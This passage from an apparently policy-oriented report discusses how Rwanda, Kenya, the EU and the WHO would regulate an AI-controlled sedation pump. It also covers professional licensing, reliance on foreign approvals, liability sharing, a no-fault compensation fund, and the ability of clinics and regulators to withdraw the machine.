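| Reports after release | Yearly updates | Quarterly reports on how stable learned software is |
| Approval by a foreign regulator | Can shorten or replace the local review | Can shorten the local review |

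Rwanda would have to assess a pump with its own dosing software under different rules from those for standalone software. For a trial of standalone software, the Rwanda FDA requires clearance from the national ethics committee, local insurance for participants, and consent forms in English, French and Kinyarwanda.

Approving the device would not settle who may give the drug. A clinical officer needs a licence to practise, and no existing professional licence covers a machine. If the pump acted alone, either the law would have to change or a named clinician would have to take responsibility for every dose. The American FDA initially refused to approve SEDASYS partly because the label on propofol restricted who could give it. Utah had to agree not to enforce part of its professional-conduct law before software could renew prescriptions.

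### Borrowing another country's approval

Small regulators often rely on larger ones because they lack the staff to repeat the same work. *Regulatory Updates- Kenya* (Ireri and Omondi, 2026) lists the authorities Kenya relies on, including the American FDA and the private bodies that certify devices for the European Union. The Kenyan board can shorten its review, speed it up, or recognise the foreign decision immediately.

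Muchangi (2025), in *Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approvals*, reports that a new agreement with the United States commits Kenya to accept FDA authorisation by December 2026. Kenya can still check that a product is the same one the FDA authorised, and the Kenyan board's own review still applies. The agreement names drugs, vaccines, diagnostics and "other health-related innovations", so it does not obviously cover a sedation pump. One aim of the American policy behind it is to help American companies sell abroad.

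Relying on another regulator's approval works well for a tablet, which is chemically the same in Nairobi and New York, but a sedation machine depends on the people and equipment around it. The FDA approved SEDASYS for endoscopy with an anaesthesia professional on site. An inspector in Kenya could confirm that a pump was identical without noticing that the clinic had no anaesthesia professional. Rwanda's rules are better because they allow a shortened review only if the intended use is also the same.

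A regulator also needs the staff to enforce its rules. The Kenyan board has formed a nine-member expert committee on devices and is hiring technical staff. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, issued *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) before it had started to register medical devices.

### The European rules and WHO guidance

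The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Software that controlled a sedative would almost certainly qualify. Its maker would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use representative data, keep technical records and automatic logs, and give users clear instructions. The software would need to be accurate, robust and secure. People with the necessary training and authority would have to be able to oversee, override and stop it.

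These duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, set the new date. The industry had asked for AI requirements to come only through existing device law, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses disappointment that they will not. But the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit duties that device law already covers equally well. It also lets makers of AI devices test them in real-world conditions, with safeguards. Sedation machines remain regulated under European device law during the delay.

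The act covers systems placed on the European market, so a machine sold only in Kenya would normally fall outside it. The act could still affect Kenyan patients, because their regulator accepts European certificates.

A clinic that wants the machine because it has no expert would struggle to meet a requirement for human oversight. One proposed solution is for the state to test and certify the machine before use instead. This could work for software that reads X-rays, but it would not work for sedation, because a sedated patient may need someone present who can open their airway.

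The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) sets out six principles, one of which is that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The organisation also warned against overestimating AI at the expense of basic investment in health care. Its 2024 guidance on large AI models recommends independent audits once a model is in wide use. A second article on ICTworks argues that the six principles create a moral duty to use AI where clinicians are scarce, but only if it enhances human abilities and does not replace them, so even this argument would not support a machine that sedates patients on its own.

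### Who would be liable

Laws differ, but courts commonly ask who controlled the thing that went wrong:

| | What it controls | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Design, software and instructions | An update delays the breathing alarm |
| Clinic | Equipment, staffing and daily checks | The oxygen cylinder is empty |
| Remote supervisor | Advice before and during treatment | The doctor approves sedation for someone who needed referral |
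| Health ministry | Where the machine goes and who must be present | It sends machines to clinics without a trained rescuer |

All four failures could affect the same patient, and each party could then blame the others. The officer who was in the room would be the easiest to blame. ICTworks wants arrangements that do not default to "the nurse should have known better". A written agreement could divide responsibility before the first patient arrives. An independent body should hold a copy of the machine's logs, because a family cannot prove that an alarm was late if only the maker has them.

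Even with good logs, few patients in a rural clinic could afford to sue a foreign company. A no-fault fund, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove who was to blame, would suit them better. Suppose it paid $50,000 for a death and $5,000 for a serious injury. If one sedation in 10,000 caused a death and one in 1,000 caused a serious injury, the fund would need $10 per patient. If the death rate were instead 1 in 400, it would need $130. A maker confident in its machine should be willing to pay for the fund, and the price an outside insurer charged would reflect how convincing it found the evidence.

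The *Declaration* requires compensation and treatment for people harmed in research, but that protection ends with the trial. The fund and prompt reporting of harm should therefore continue into ordinary use. Yearly reports would be too slow for sedation. Within a day, the clinic should report any death, use of the bag and mask, or missed alarm, so the regulator can warn other clinics about a bad batch of ketamine or a faulty update.

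### The right to withdraw the machine

Reporting is useful only if somebody can act on it. The officer should be free to refuse to use the machine on a particular patient. The clinic and the ministry should be able to stop using it without paying a penalty, and the regulator should be able to suspend it everywhere.

A clinic may find it difficult to stop using the machine. After two years, the officers may have lost their skill with the haematoma block, and the clinic may have stopped buying lidocaine. If the machine then proves dangerous, its maker can argue that the ministry would leave patients with no care by withdrawing it. By then this might be true, even if it was not when the machine arrived. The maker may also stop selling the machine for its own reasons, as Ethicon did with SEDASYS.

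The contract should require the maker to give notice before withdrawing support, and to provide spare parts and money for retraining. The clinic should keep local anaesthetic in stock and treat some suitable patients without the machine every month, so that it can always offer an alternative.
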